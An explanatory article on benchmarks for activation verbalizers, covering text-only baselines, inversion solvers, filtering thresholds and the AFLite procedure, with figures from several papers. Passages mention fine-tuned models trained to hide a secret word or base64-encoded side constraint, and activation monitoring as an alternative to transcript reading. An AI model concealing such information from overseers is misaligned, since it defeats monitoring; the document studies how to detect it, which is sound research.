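# Adversarial Filtering and Separate Scoring of Text-Answerable Items in Verbalization Benchmarks

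## What makes a benchmark item answerable from the input text?

For each token (a word or a piece of one), every layer of a language model computes a vector of thousands of numbers. People can't read these vectors, called activations, directly, so researchers have built language models that translate them. Such a model, called a verbalizer, takes activations from another model, the target model, and either describes them in words or answers questions about them. Researchers hope verbalizers will reveal information that the target model's output omits, such as a goal it was trained to have or a suspicion that it is being tested.

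Each item in a benchmark for verbalizers has an input text for the target model, a question, and an answer that counts as correct. The experimenters know the input text because they chose it, and whoever audits a model usually has it too. If a model that sees only the text and the question also gets the item right, a verbalizer's correct answer is poor evidence that the activations contributed anything beyond the text.

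Four verbalizer designs come up repeatedly. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) copies a single activation from the target model's run on one text into a run on a different prompt. In the prompt "The largest city in x", for example, the copied activation replaces that of "x", and the model finishes the sentence without any extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt proposed along with the LatentQA task, fine-tunes the verbalizer on triplets of activations, question and answer, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Activation oracles are verbalizers trained on LatentQA, yes/no classification questions and the prediction of neighbouring text, with about a million examples in all (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*). A natural language autoencoder pairs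 a verbalizer that writes a free-form description of one activation with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the description, and both are trained to make the reconstruction close to the original (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

### One item, two explanations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its test data with the triple (United States, currency, dollar). Suppose the target model processes "released in the United States on May 2, 2003.", one of the input texts printed in the paper. The experimenter gives a copy of the activations to the verbalizer with a question about the country's currency. The verbalizer generates up to 20 tokens, and the item counts as correct if "dollar" appears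 anywhere among them.

If the verbalizer answers "dollar", it gets the same score whether it decoded the answer from the activations or supplied it from its own weights. In the first case, the target model retrieved facts about the country, including its currency, on reaching "United States", and this left a trace in the activations that the verbalizer decoded. In the second, the activations carried only the identity of the country, and the verbalizer, itself a language model, supplied the currency from its general knowledge.

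Even in the second case, the verbalizer got the information about the United States from the activations, since LIT gives it only activations and a question, not the text. But the experimenter already had that information. Anthropic's summary of the activation oracle work describes a similar worry. A target model may have represented several details about a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could learn to combine them itself and report "Irish" as if the target model had inferred it.

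Ghandeharioun and colleagues noted early that the computation after the patch can add information, so a correct answer does not guarantee that the copied activation stored all of it. The way they built their test set makes this problem worse. They took facts in the form of triples, sampled Wikipedia passages that mention the subject, and kept only facts where the model's continuation of a text prompt contained the right answer within 20 tokens. This filter is reasonable because a fact the model never learned cannot appear in its activations. But the same model then served as the verbalizer, so the verbalizer could already produce every fact in the final 1,453 datapoints from text.

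On country currencies, the Patchscope scored 51.0% and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, scored 17.7%. The probe had few training examples and one guess per item, whereas the Patchscope used a whole language model and was counted correct if patching into any layer produced the right word. Some of the gap may reflect information that the probe failed to extract, and some may come from the language model's own knowledge of currencies. The two figures don't show how much each contributed.

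### The text-only comparison

Li and colleagues tested whether a model could answer the questions from the input text alone. They gave the verbalizer model the text and the question, without activations, and compared its accuracy with that of LIT and Patchscopes. This text-only baseline was zero-shot, meaning the model received no training for the task. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and in the main comparison the same model served as target and verbalizer. LIT received the activations of all tokens from one layer and gave one answer, while Patchscopes received the activation of a single token but had one attempt for every layer of the verbalizer. Li and colleagues averaged the accuracy of both methods over the first 15 source layers.

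The six tasks are feature-extraction tasks, in which the text mentions a subject and the question asks for one of its attributes. A dagger means that Li and colleagues found a statistically significant difference from the text-only score.

| Task (number of examples) | Llama3: LIT | Llama3: Patchscopes | Llama3: text only | Ministral: LIT | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
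| Currency of a country (128) | 0.79 | 0.31† | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Food of a country (36) | 0.45† | 0.21† | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position (1,344) | 0.66† | 0.41† | 0.59 | 0.59† | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport (1,088) | 0.84† | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78† | 0.61† | 0.83 |
| Company behind a product (864) | 0.67 | 0.32† | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star (176) | 0.41 | 0.28† | 0.43 | 0.39† | 0.15† | 0.67 |
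| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The text-only model ties with LIT on Llama3 and beats it on Ministral. Patchscopes scores lowest on both. Its scores are unreliable, since a rerun on Llama3 with the jobs in a different order gave an average of 0.49 instead of 0.38, but 0.49 is still well below the text-only model's score.

LIT and the text-only model tie on Llama3 in the plain average, which counts every task equally, so 36 questions about food weigh as much as 1,344 about athletes' positions. Weighting each task by its number of examples gives LIT about 0.71 and the text-only model about 0.66, because LIT's two significant wins are on the two largest tasks. On Ministral, the text-only model still leads under this weighting, 0.69 to 0.66. The claim that LIT never beats the text-only model is therefore true of the plain averages but not of every task. However, LIT's wins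 may not come from privileged access. Li and colleagues point out elsewhere in the paper that LIT training teaches short answers, while an untrained chat model tends to ramble and may not reach the answer within 20 tokens.

The near-equal averages show that a model with no access to the target model's internals can score 0.64 on these tasks, so that score alone does not establish that a verbalizer conveyed anything about those internals. Li and colleagues conclude that such tasks can show whether information about the input was lost during processing, but not whether the target model added knowledge of its own. They also reconstructed the input text from the activations (text inversion), which further suggests that the activations retain much of the input.

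Equal averages do not show that LIT made no use of its activations, which were its only source for the subject of the text, or that the two methods succeed on the same items. Two methods that each get 67% of items right may both be right on as few as 34%. Li and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the number of items only one method got right with the number only the other got right. The test can find no significant difference even when the methods disagree on many items, provided the disagreements roughly balance. Identifying which items can be answered from the input text therefore requires checking each item individually.

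### Four routes to a text-only answer

In the simplest case, the text states the answer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), for example, pairs each text of at most 64 tokens with two questions written by a language model, one about the gist and one about a detail. A judge model then scores the verbalizers' direct answers against the source text. This suits the paper's purpose of measuring hallucination, but anyone with the text could answer the questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that a language model with the full input would likely score high on all five of their own evaluations, which they use only to compare autoencoders with each other, mainly at different points of a training run.

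Whether an item is answerable also depends on which text the solver sees. Some of the questions used to train activation oracles, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", are about the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Sometimes the activations come only from the user's message. A solver given the whole conversation can still look up the answer in the system prompt, while one given only the user's message has to guess.

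The currency item is answerable in a different way, by combining a subject named in the text with world knowledge. The fragment about a release date does not mention money, but anyone who can read it can answer "dollar" without the activations. All six tasks in Li and colleagues' comparison allow this. The knowledge may also be a loose association rather than a fact. Li and colleagues found some answers in their own PersonaQA test guessable because a person's name can hint at their country of origin.

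Other items can be answered from the question alone, or nearly so. "Is this sentiment positive?" has two possible answers, so a solver that always replies "yes" will be right half the time on a balanced set. Open questions can have the same weakness if few answers are plausible. For example, few sports are popular, and a method that gets one attempt per layer has more than thirty chances to name the right one. Li and colleagues suspect that this explains some otherwise surprising Patchscopes successes. Since the solver does not need the input text for these items, a careful evaluator would also run it on the question alone.

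Finally, items can be answerable because of regularities across the test set, which are the hardest cause to spot by reading individual items. If many of the countries in a currency test use the euro, a classifier trained on some of the items would learn to answer "euro" whenever the text looks European, and would do well on the remaining items without knowing any particular country's currency. A zero-shot model cannot exploit this regularity because it is given one item at a time and never learns which answers are common, so the comparison by Li and colleagues would miss it. Finding such regularities requires a solver trained on other items from the same source.

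An item can be answerable in more than one way. For example, the answer "dollar" follows from world knowledge, and it may also be one of the most frequent answers in the set.

### Answerable by whom, and under which rule?

Because the routes require different things of a solver, an item is text-answerable only relative to a particular solver. An item consists of an input text *x*, a question *q* and a correct answer *a*. A text-only solver *S* produces an output from *x* and *q*, or from *q* alone, and a scoring rule *r* determines whether that output matches *a*. The item is text-answerable relative to *S* and *r* if the output matches, and text-unanswerable otherwise. Some papers use the terms input-solvable and input-unsolvable instead.

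Whether an item counts as text-answerable depends heavily on the solver. On the 176 constellation questions, the text-only Ministral scored 0.67 and the text-only Llama3 scored 0.43, so at least about 40 questions change label when one model replaces the other. The label also depends on the scoring rule, since a correct answer at the 25th token counts as a failure under the 20-token rule.

Privileged information is a different sort of concept, because it concerns what an observer's evidence can establish and not what some solver happens to get right. Li and colleagues call information privileged when one can obtain it by inspecting internal states and cannot obtain it by black-box access such as prompting. A more formal version is available in a draft of October 2026. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, starts from a single forward pass π of the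 target model, by which he means the weights, the input and the computation together. Let $A^{proc}(\pi)$ be the set of all statements that are true of that pass. A monitor observes some part of it, $X(\pi)$, which could be the transcript, one activation or several. If the monitor observes $x$, the statements that its observation settles are

$$A_X(x) = \bigcap \{A^{proc}(\pi') : X(\pi') = x\}.$$

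An observation settles a statement if the statement is true of every forward pass that would have produced that observation. Let $A_{input}$ be the statements that the input text settles by itself. Then $A_X \setminus A_{input}$ contains the statements that the monitor can establish but that can't be established from the text alone. Denamganaï does not call this set "privileged information", but the set captures the part of that idea that concerns the input.

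In the currency item, "the text mentions the United States" belongs to $A_{input}$. The benchmark question is about the country's currency, which is the dollar whatever the target model does, so the answer cannot belong to the difference. The interesting question is about the model. For example, "the target model has represented the dollar as the currency at layer 15" could belong to the difference. Other weights could process the same text without forming that representation, so the text does not settle the claim, but the activation might.

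Suppose an evaluator rewrote the item to ask which currency the target model has in mind. A text-only solver would still say "dollar" and would probably be right, since nearly every competent language model has learned the same fact. The text does not settle what the target model has in mind, but it makes the answer easy to guess. An item can therefore meet the definition of privileged information and still be answerable from the text. Evaluators who want evidence of privileged access have to look for cases where the text does not settle the target model's state and the state is hard to guess.

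Fine-tuning can create items that cannot be answered from the input text alone. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test with models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three fine-tuned versions of one base model received the same text, and an unchanged verbalizer gave three different answers, so the text cannot account for the difference.

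The set difference shows where a monitor that reads only activations could have an advantage over a transcript reader, but it does not guarantee an overall advantage. Denamganaï observes that such a monitor may lack details that are plain in the transcript, so it can do worse on statements in $A_{input}$. The set difference excludes what the input settles, but the definition by Li and colleagues also excludes what prompting would reveal. Anthropic's summary mentions a task, Secret Side Constraint, in which black-box prompting can make the target model reveal its secret. If the input text did not settle that secret, it would count as privileged under the set difference but not under the stricter definition.

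In Secret Side Constraint, according to Karvonen and colleagues, the target model's prompt contains a hidden instruction in base64, a standard encoding that turns data into ordinary characters. They say that none of the secrets in their tests can be recovered from the prompt alone, but based on their description, a text-only solver that can decode base64 might well recover this one.

### What a failed solver leaves open

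One text-only solver's failure on an item therefore doesn't show that all text-only solvers must fail it. A larger model might identify the constellation, a more concise one might fit the answer into 20 tokens, and a solver trained on similar items might learn a pattern. The answer key could also be wrong.

A text-only model's failure on an item does not show that the activations contain the answer. In the main comparison by Li and colleagues, the target model, the verbalizer and the text-only solver all started from the same weights. If Llama3 cannot name a star's constellation when given the text, it probably never learned the fact, and in that case its activations will not contain it either. Discarding every item that the text-only model answered would leave many items like this, which a verbalizer could fail even if it read the activations accurately.

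Evaluators can deal with text-answerable items in two ways. They can remove or replace them, which is called adversarial filtering when the choice depends on whether a particular model or classifier gets the item right. Or they can keep every item and report separate scores for the text-answerable and text-unanswerable ones, which is called stratified reporting. Removal produces a single score on a harder test, but it ties the test to the solver used for filtering. Separate scoring keeps the text-answerable items, which are still useful for checking whether activations retain information about the input. It also shows differences that a total score would hide. For example, suppose two verbalizers both score 64 on a benchmark of 100 items, 64 of which are text-answerable. One could have answered all the text-answerable items and nothing else, while the other answered 40 of those and 24 of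 the remaining 36. Only the second result would be a reason to look for privileged information.

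## How do evaluators decide that a text-only model has solved an item?

To label an item as text-answerable, an evaluator must decide which model to use, how much text to show it, and how many correct answers count as a solution.

### How much text the solver sees

In a test of activation oracles on backtracking, the text-only solver's score depended heavily on how much text it was given. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and they sometimes backtrack, dropping one approach to try another, often with the word "Wait". Researchers generated 2,000 chains of thought on arithmetic problems with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, and selected points where the preceding text did not make the reason for backtracking obvious. They gave the oracle the activations of a few tokens around each point and asked why the model was about to backtrack. A text-only solver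 given just those tokens got 0 of 181 cases right. With the user's prompt added, it got 51 right (28%).

The oracle did better than both solvers, but the score of 0 is mostly due to how little information the solver had. A language model computes each token's activations from that token and everything before it, so the activations of "Wait" can carry information about the whole problem, while the word itself carries almost none. Giving the solver the user's prompt closed part of the gap, but it still could not read the chain of thought between the prompt and the turn. For the filtering itself, the researchers gave a language model the preceding text, which is a fairer comparison.

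The solver's text should also stop where the activations stop. After "Wait", a model usually then explains what it got wrong, so a solver given one extra sentence could copy the answer.

On some tasks, whether an item counts as text-answerable depends almost entirely on which text the solver can read. The same researchers asked the oracle which tokens came before a given segment of a chain of thought. The oracle's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was about 45%, compared with 19.5% for a language model that read only the segment. A solver that also had the preceding text could copy the tokens from it.

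At minimum, a solver sees only the question. In another of these tests, the oracle chose among four explanations for each of 15 reasoning shifts and got 66% right. A language model that read only the segment's text, such as ". Wait", got 47%. Those tokens hardly narrow down the explanation, so the model's score must come from how the options were written or from luck. Luck is possible because 47% is only seven of the 15 questions, and random guessing would get seven or more right about 6% of the time.

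The choice among these solvers depends on the purpose of the test. An auditor who has the transcript needs a solver that reads the full text up to the last activation. Narrower solvers, which see less of the text, help locate a leak. Rewriting the options may repair an item that can be solved from the question alone, but it will not help if the answer is in the user's prompt.

The comparison also depends on how many tokens' activations the verbalizer receives. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the full text and asked why it was about to backtrack. An oracle for the same model scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation, worse than the text-only answer. It matched that answer with about 20 tokens and scored 2.10 with the last 50. An evaluator who tested only the single-token version would have concluded that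 reading the text was better.

### Answering from reconstructed text

A solver with the full text may have information that is missing from the activations. Li and colleagues therefore built a solver that gets only the text they could recover from the activations. One model, the inverter, turns the activations back into text, and a second model answers the question from that text without access to the activations.

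They trained the inverters to reproduce passages from the target model's layer 15 activations, using 8.8 million web passages from the MS MARCO collection. For the activations of all tokens together, the inverter was a fine-tuned copy of Llama3. For the last token's activation alone, they trained both Llama3 and T5-Base, a smaller model that processes its whole input before generating text.

Reconstructions from all activations were almost perfect, with a BLEU score of 95.5 on the benchmark texts, which the inverter had not seen in training. BLEU measures overlap in wording on a scale up to 100. From a single activation, T5-Base scored 13.3 and Llama3 scored 6.5. These reconstructions tend to keep the structure of the sentence but change the details. T5-Base turned "released in the United States on May 2, 2003" into "released in the United States on September 23, 2003", which still allows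 a question about the country's currency to be answered. It also turned "Percy Snow and Eric Snow" into "Michael Swan and Joe Swan", so a question about Percy Snow's sport can't be answered from the reconstruction.

Two versions of Llama3 then answered the benchmark questions from the reconstructed text. One was the ordinary chat model. Li and colleagues had trained the other on LatentQA, the questions used to train LIT, but with the input text in place of the activations. The table compares both models with verbalizers that read the same layer and had one attempt per item.

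| Method (Llama3, layer 15) | Currency | Food | Position | Sport | Company | Constellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All activations** | | | | | | |
| LIT | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Reconstructed text, chat model | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Reconstructed text, LatentQA-trained model | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| **One activation** | | | | | | |
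| Patchscopes | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| T5-Base reconstruction, chat model | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| T5-Base reconstruction, LatentQA-trained model | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Li and colleagues write that inversion "always outperforms" verbalization under these conditions. With a single activation, this is true except on constellations, where the difference is 0.01. When the verbalizer receives every token's activations, the claim is false, because LIT beats both text-only models on the two athlete tasks, which contain two thirds of the examples. In that setting, the chat model's scores from the reconstructed text are within 0.01 of its scores from the original text on every task, so reconstruction adds little to the ordinary full-text comparison.

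Reconstruction is more informative for a single activation, where it shows that a reader of imperfect text can still beat Patchscopes. On athletes' sports, Patchscopes scores 0.16 with one attempt from layer 15, compared with 0.49 from reconstructed text. With an attempt for every layer, as in the main comparison, Patchscopes scores 0.73. A comparison is therefore fair only if the verbalizer and the solver get the same number of attempts.

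The 20-token limit also penalizes chat models, which tend to give long answers. Li and colleagues suggest that text-only scores might rise with a higher limit or with training for brevity. Their table gives some reason to doubt this, since the LatentQA-trained model learned from the same short answers as LIT, yet did worse than the chat model on five of the six tasks (0.39 against 0.76 on sports). Perhaps the training shortened its answers and also made it worse at these questions. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could ask the chat model for a one-word answer, or raise the limit for every method.

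A failure by this kind of solver is weak evidence that the activation has lost the text, because the inverter may be poor. Li and colleagues stopped training T5-Base after at most two days, before it had converged. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* shows how much a better inverter can recover. Its inverter also works from a single activation, and a separate model, Qwen3-32B, uses the reconstruction to answer questions about the source text. When the inverter was trained only to reproduce Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's input text, the answers scored 0.458 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the best direct verbalizer's 0.492. The researchers then generated several reconstructions of each training text and trained the inverter to prefer those that scored better. After four rounds, the answers scored 0.608.

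Part of the reward came from how well Qwen3-32B could answer questions of the same kind from the reconstruction, so the inverter learned to preserve the information such questions ask about. This makes it a stronger solver but a less purely textual one. Reconstructed text comes from activations and could carry information about the target model that was not in the input. Li and colleagues think this unlikely for their inverters because the training rewarded only exact reproduction. That argument is weaker for an inverter also rewarded for making questions answerable.

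### Which model does the solving

The natural first choice for the text-only model is the verbalizer's base model, meaning the model before verbalizer training. It has the same general knowledge as the verbalizer, so it directly tests whether the verbalizer could have recovered the text and answered from memory. A stronger model instead tests whether anyone with the transcript could have found the answer. If only the stronger model solves an item, an auditor with access to that model would not need the verbalizer for the item. But the verbalizer may well have needed the activations, since its base model could not get the answer from the text.

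The base model can fail an item by refusing to answer it, while the verbalizer, after its own training, may no longer refuse. An evaluator could then label the item text-unanswerable even though the verbalizer can answer it from memory. The backtracking study also tested activation oracles on topics that Qwen3-32B censors, such as the persecution of Falun Gong and the Tiananmen Square protests. An oracle that received no activations revealed censored facts more readily than one that received them, and on some prompts it gave better answers. The researchers suspect that training the oracle had partly undone the model's tendency to refuse, but they used only three sensitive prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

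Evaluators can catch items that the verbalizer answers from the question alone by running it without activations. This tests the same weights, including everything that training changed. A correct answer shows that the question was enough, but a wrong answer is weaker evidence that the activations were needed, because a verbalizer that always received activations in training may behave erratically without them.

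The most demanding text-only solver is a model that receives the verbalizer's full training, with text in place of the activations. Bauer and colleagues describe one in a footnote. They trained it on the same objective as the oracle and let it read everything in the context window up to the point where the activations were taken. In a single comparison early in the project, it performed similarly to the oracle, but they say they are too uncertain about the result to offer it as strong evidence.

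Bauer and colleagues write that if the result held on all tasks, oracles would be no more useful than a text reader for monitoring a model. Oracles would still be useful for finding out whether a particular activation contains a piece of information, or for auditing a different model.

Calling this solver text-only is complicated because it starts as a copy of the target model. When it reads the same text, it can compute much the same activations, and its training may teach it to report on them. Bauer and colleagues give this as the reason the approach might work. The solver's success would therefore show that an auditor does not need to extract activations, but not that any reader could infer the answer from the text. The solver loses this advantage if the target has been fine-tuned and the solver has not, because it cannot recompute what the target learned in fine-tuning, such as a secret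 word.

Some benchmark builders rely on a language model's judgement instead of running a solver. For their training data, Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split chains of thought in two and write questions about the second part. They told it to make the questions hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. They warn that language models are not very good at writing such questions or at telling good ones from bad, and note that one can explicitly check whether a text-only monitor finds a test hard.

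### How many correct answers count

Li and colleagues gave their text-only model one try per item. More elaborate rules come from visual question answering, where models answer questions about images and evaluators look for questions that a model can answer without the image. MMStar and MMMU-Pro are early examples of benchmarks built with such a check. Removing the image leaves the model with only the question, whereas a text-only solver for verbalization usually keeps the whole input and lacks only the activations.

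Blind solvers sometimes guess correctly, and the decision rule determines how many good items are lost as a result. Suppose an item has four options and the solver makes $n$ independent tries, each with probability $p$ of being correct. If the rule removes items with at least $k$ correct tries, the probability of removal is

$$P(\text{removed}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

For a solver that guesses at random, $p$ is 0.25. If it gets ten tries and any correct answer removes the item, the probability of removing an item is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or 94.4%, so nearly the whole benchmark would be removed even if the text contained no clues to the answers. If removal requires at least six correct answers, random guessing removes only 2.0% of items.

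The stricter requirement has a drawback. The table also includes a solver that can rule out two of the four options from the text, and one that nearly always answers correctly.

| Rule | Random guessing (p = 0.25) | Two options ruled out (p = 0.5) | Usually right (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| At least 1 of 10 correct | 94.4% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| At least 4 of 10 correct | 22.4% | 82.8% | over 99.9% |
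| At least 6 of 10 correct | 2.0% | 37.7% | 99.8% |

Requiring six correct answers filters out the items that the solver can answer from the text, but keeps most of those where the text eliminates only half the options. A verbalizer that recovers the text will still score well above chance on these remaining items.

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a rule of this type. The benchmark tests whether a caption can stand in for an image, using multiple-choice questions written by language models. To find questions that could be answered without the image, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B each question ten times, shuffling the options each time. They discarded a question if the model's accuracy exceeded a threshold "slightly above random chance", which varied with the number of options. The exact threshold makes a big difference. If a model guessed at random on four-option questions,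 discarding those with at least three correct answers out of ten would remove 47% of them, while discarding those with at least four would remove 22%.

Yang and colleagues also required the model to pick an option every time. A solver that may decline to answer can look much weaker than it is. In a separate test, they gave the same model questions with an empty caption and an extra option, "Cannot answer from the caption." It chose that option up to 92.6% of the time. An evaluator who allowed that option in the filter would count those refusals as failures without learning whether the model could have guessed the answers.

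An evaluator can also ask many models once instead of asking one model repeatedly. In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, the DatologyAI team (2026) put questions from 33 image datasets to 27 models without the images. For open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, the team discarded an item if even one model solved it. (A figure caption in the paper describes a slightly looser rule, under which one success would not be enough to discard an item.) For multiple-choice and counting questions, the team required more models to succeed, since 27 independent guesses among four options would include at least one correct answer 99.96% of the time. The filter removed 72% of the general questions about images.

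*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest of these rules. The researchers replaced each image with a white canvas and removed the item if any of four models answered correctly under any of the answer orders they tried. They also excluded yes/no questions and questions containing "or". Together, these filters reduced one dataset from 6,300 items to 4,863 and another from 4,400 to 2,116.

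Yes/no questions are hard to label individually under any rule, because a model that favors one answer distorts the labels. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On one sycophancy test, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance. But the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the two kinds of case well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A text-only solver that always answered "No" would appear to solve every item whose correct answer is "No" and none of the others. For such questions, it makes more sense to report how well the solver's probabilities separate the "Yes" items from the "No" items across the whole set than to sort items by its answers.

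### Why repeated tries are not independent

A model's tries at an item are not independent guesses, although the calculations above assume they are. Shuffling the options helps when a model always picks the first one, because it will then be right on about a quarter of the shuffles, much like a random guesser. But a model may also choose the same answer wherever it appears in the list, in which case it will be right on all ten tries or none. If the answer it chooses is correct for a quarter of the items, the rules "any correct" and "at least six correct" both remove exactly 25% of the items, not the 94.4% and 2.0% calculated for independent guesses.

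Different models also share training data, and many belong to the same family, so they tend to get the same items right and wrong. The DatologyAI team found that nearly all of its models could answer some science-diagram questions without the image, such as how many stages there are in a mosquito's development, which is common knowledge. In other cases, models rely on a shared assumption that is usually right, such as that a toilet is white. Agreement among models doesn't show whether they used knowledge or a stereotype, but in both cases the item can be answered without the image.

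The figures from Vo and colleagues also suggest that the formula for random guessing overstates how many items a filter removes by accident. If their questions had four options, one independent guess by each of four models would remove 68% of the items. Their filters removed 23% of one dataset and 52% of the other, even counting the yes/no and "or" questions. The models may have declined to answer questions about a blank canvas, or they may have repeated the same wrong guesses. An evaluator can estimate the real rate of accidental removal by running the same solver on questions whose correct answer has been assigned at random among the options, since any success on those must be luck.

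## How does AFLite remove predictable items?

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, trains many simple classifiers on different parts of a dataset and removes the items they most reliably get right. A classifier trained on part of a currency test can learn that most answers are "euro", which a solver given one item at a time cannot. AFLite was designed to produce harder commonsense questions for language models, so an evaluator has to change the classifiers' input to find text-answerable items in a verbalization benchmark.

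### From replacing wrong answers to removing items

AFLite grew out of a method for repairing multiple-choice questions. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 questions built from video captions. Each question describes the start of an event, such as a woman sitting down at a piano, and offers four endings. The correct ending usually came from the real caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Machine-written endings can differ from human ones in length or word choice, so a model might pick the human ending without understanding the event.

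The researchers generated 1,023 candidate endings for each question and used nine at a time. In each round, they trained a classifier on 80% of the questions to tell real endings from generated ones, then applied it to the other 20%. A generated ending was "easy" if the classifier scored it below the real one. They replaced two easy endings per question with higher-scoring candidates. Over many rounds, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance.

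The filter was deliberately limited to style. It combined four small models, three of which took only the sentence containing the ending as input. The fourth took the lengths of the context and ending, along with the probability a language model assigned to the text. The filter was meant to keep endings that were easy to reject because they made no physical sense.

BERT, a larger pretrained model, soon scored over 86% on SWAG, close to the human 88%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, found that it still scored 74.8% when shown only the endings. The small models in the filter had missed differences that BERT could detect. For their new dataset, they used BERT as the filter and a better language model to write the endings. They needed the better language model because BERT could recognize so many of SWAG's machine-written endings that replacing them never brought its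 accuracy below about 75%. On the finished HellaSwag, BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%.

HellaSwag no longer has this protection against newer models. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, removed the question or replaced it with filler text, and about 68% of model predictions stayed the same. Some of those unchanged predictions were wrong, but the paper's breakdown for Qwen 2.5 32B implies that the model picks the correct ending without the question about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

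An open question such as "What is the country's currency?" has no wrong answers to replace. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, which removes whole items instead and needs no text generator. The WINOGRANDE questions ask what a word refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large." Most come in pairs, called twins, in which changing one word ("large" to "small") changes the answer.

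### The procedure

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) described AFLite in general form. The evaluator chooses the number of random splits *m*, the number of training items per split *t*, the maximum number of items removed per round *k*, a threshold τ and a target size *n*. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Train a "warm-up" model on a small sample of the dataset and discard that sample. Run the model on every other item and store the vector it computes for each one (its embedding).
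2. Split the stored items at random *m* times, each time with *t* items for training and the rest held out.
3. On each split, train a linear classifier, which predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Record its predictions for the held-out items.
4. Give each item a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that are correct.
5. Remove the *k* items with the highest scores, but none that score below τ.
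6. Go back to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when fewer than *k* items reach the threshold or when the dataset has shrunk to about *n* items.

AFLite counts only held-out predictions because a classifier can memorize the answers to its own training items. It also discards the warm-up sample because the warm-up model was trained on its answers. The embeddings stay fixed, so each round trains only linear classifiers, which takes far less compute than retraining a model like BERT.

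For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues began with about 53,000 questions that crowd workers had checked. They used 6,000 to fine-tune RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and computed embeddings for the other 47,000. In each round, they trained 64 classifiers on 10,000 questions apiece and removed up to 500 questions with scores of at least 0.75. The filtered dataset had 12,282 questions, about a quarter of the 47,000. The filtering must have taken about 70 rounds and 4,500 classifiers.

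With these settings, the scores become coarser as the dataset shrinks. In the first round, each question is held out in about 50 of the 64 splits. Near the end, training uses most of the remaining questions, so each is held out only about a dozen times, and a single prediction can change whether a question stays.

### One round on six items

Suppose a benchmark has six texts that each mention a place, and the question for each is whether the local currency is the euro. The embedding records only whether the place is in Europe. For each item, the classifier predicts the more common answer among training items with the same embedding, or "yes" if there is a tie or no such item.

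In this example, each classifier trains on two of the six items. There are 15 possible pairs, and using all of them gives each item ten held-out predictions. The evaluator removes at most two items per round and sets the threshold at 0.75 and the target size at three.

| Place in the text | Correct answer | Round 1 predictions | Round 1 score | Result | Round 2 predictions | Round 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
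| Lyon | yes | 8 yes, 2 no | 0.80 | removed | – | – |
| Vienna | yes | 8 yes, 2 no | 0.80 | removed | – | – |
| Dublin | yes | 8 yes, 2 no | 0.80 | kept (tie) | 1 yes, 2 no | 0.33 |
| Copenhagen | no | 10 yes | 0.00 | kept | 3 yes | 0.00 |
| Nairobi | no | 10 yes | 0.00 | kept | 3 yes | 0.00 |
| Martinique | yes | 6 yes, 4 no | 0.60 | kept | 1 yes, 2 no | 0.33 |

Lyon, Vienna and Dublin tie for the highest score. The algorithm can remove only two of them, and in this example it removes the first two in the list, Lyon and Vienna. In the second round, four items remain and each has three held-out predictions. Dublin's score drops from 0.80 to 0.33 because the only other European item left is Copenhagen, where people pay in kroner. No item now reaches the threshold, so the algorithm stops and keeps all four.

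With only the first round's scores, the evaluator would have removed Dublin next, even though the pattern that made it predictable had already disappeared. Scores can also rise between rounds, because in a larger dataset, removing the items that follow one pattern may make a second pattern easier to learn. An evaluator who ran a single round would miss that second pattern.

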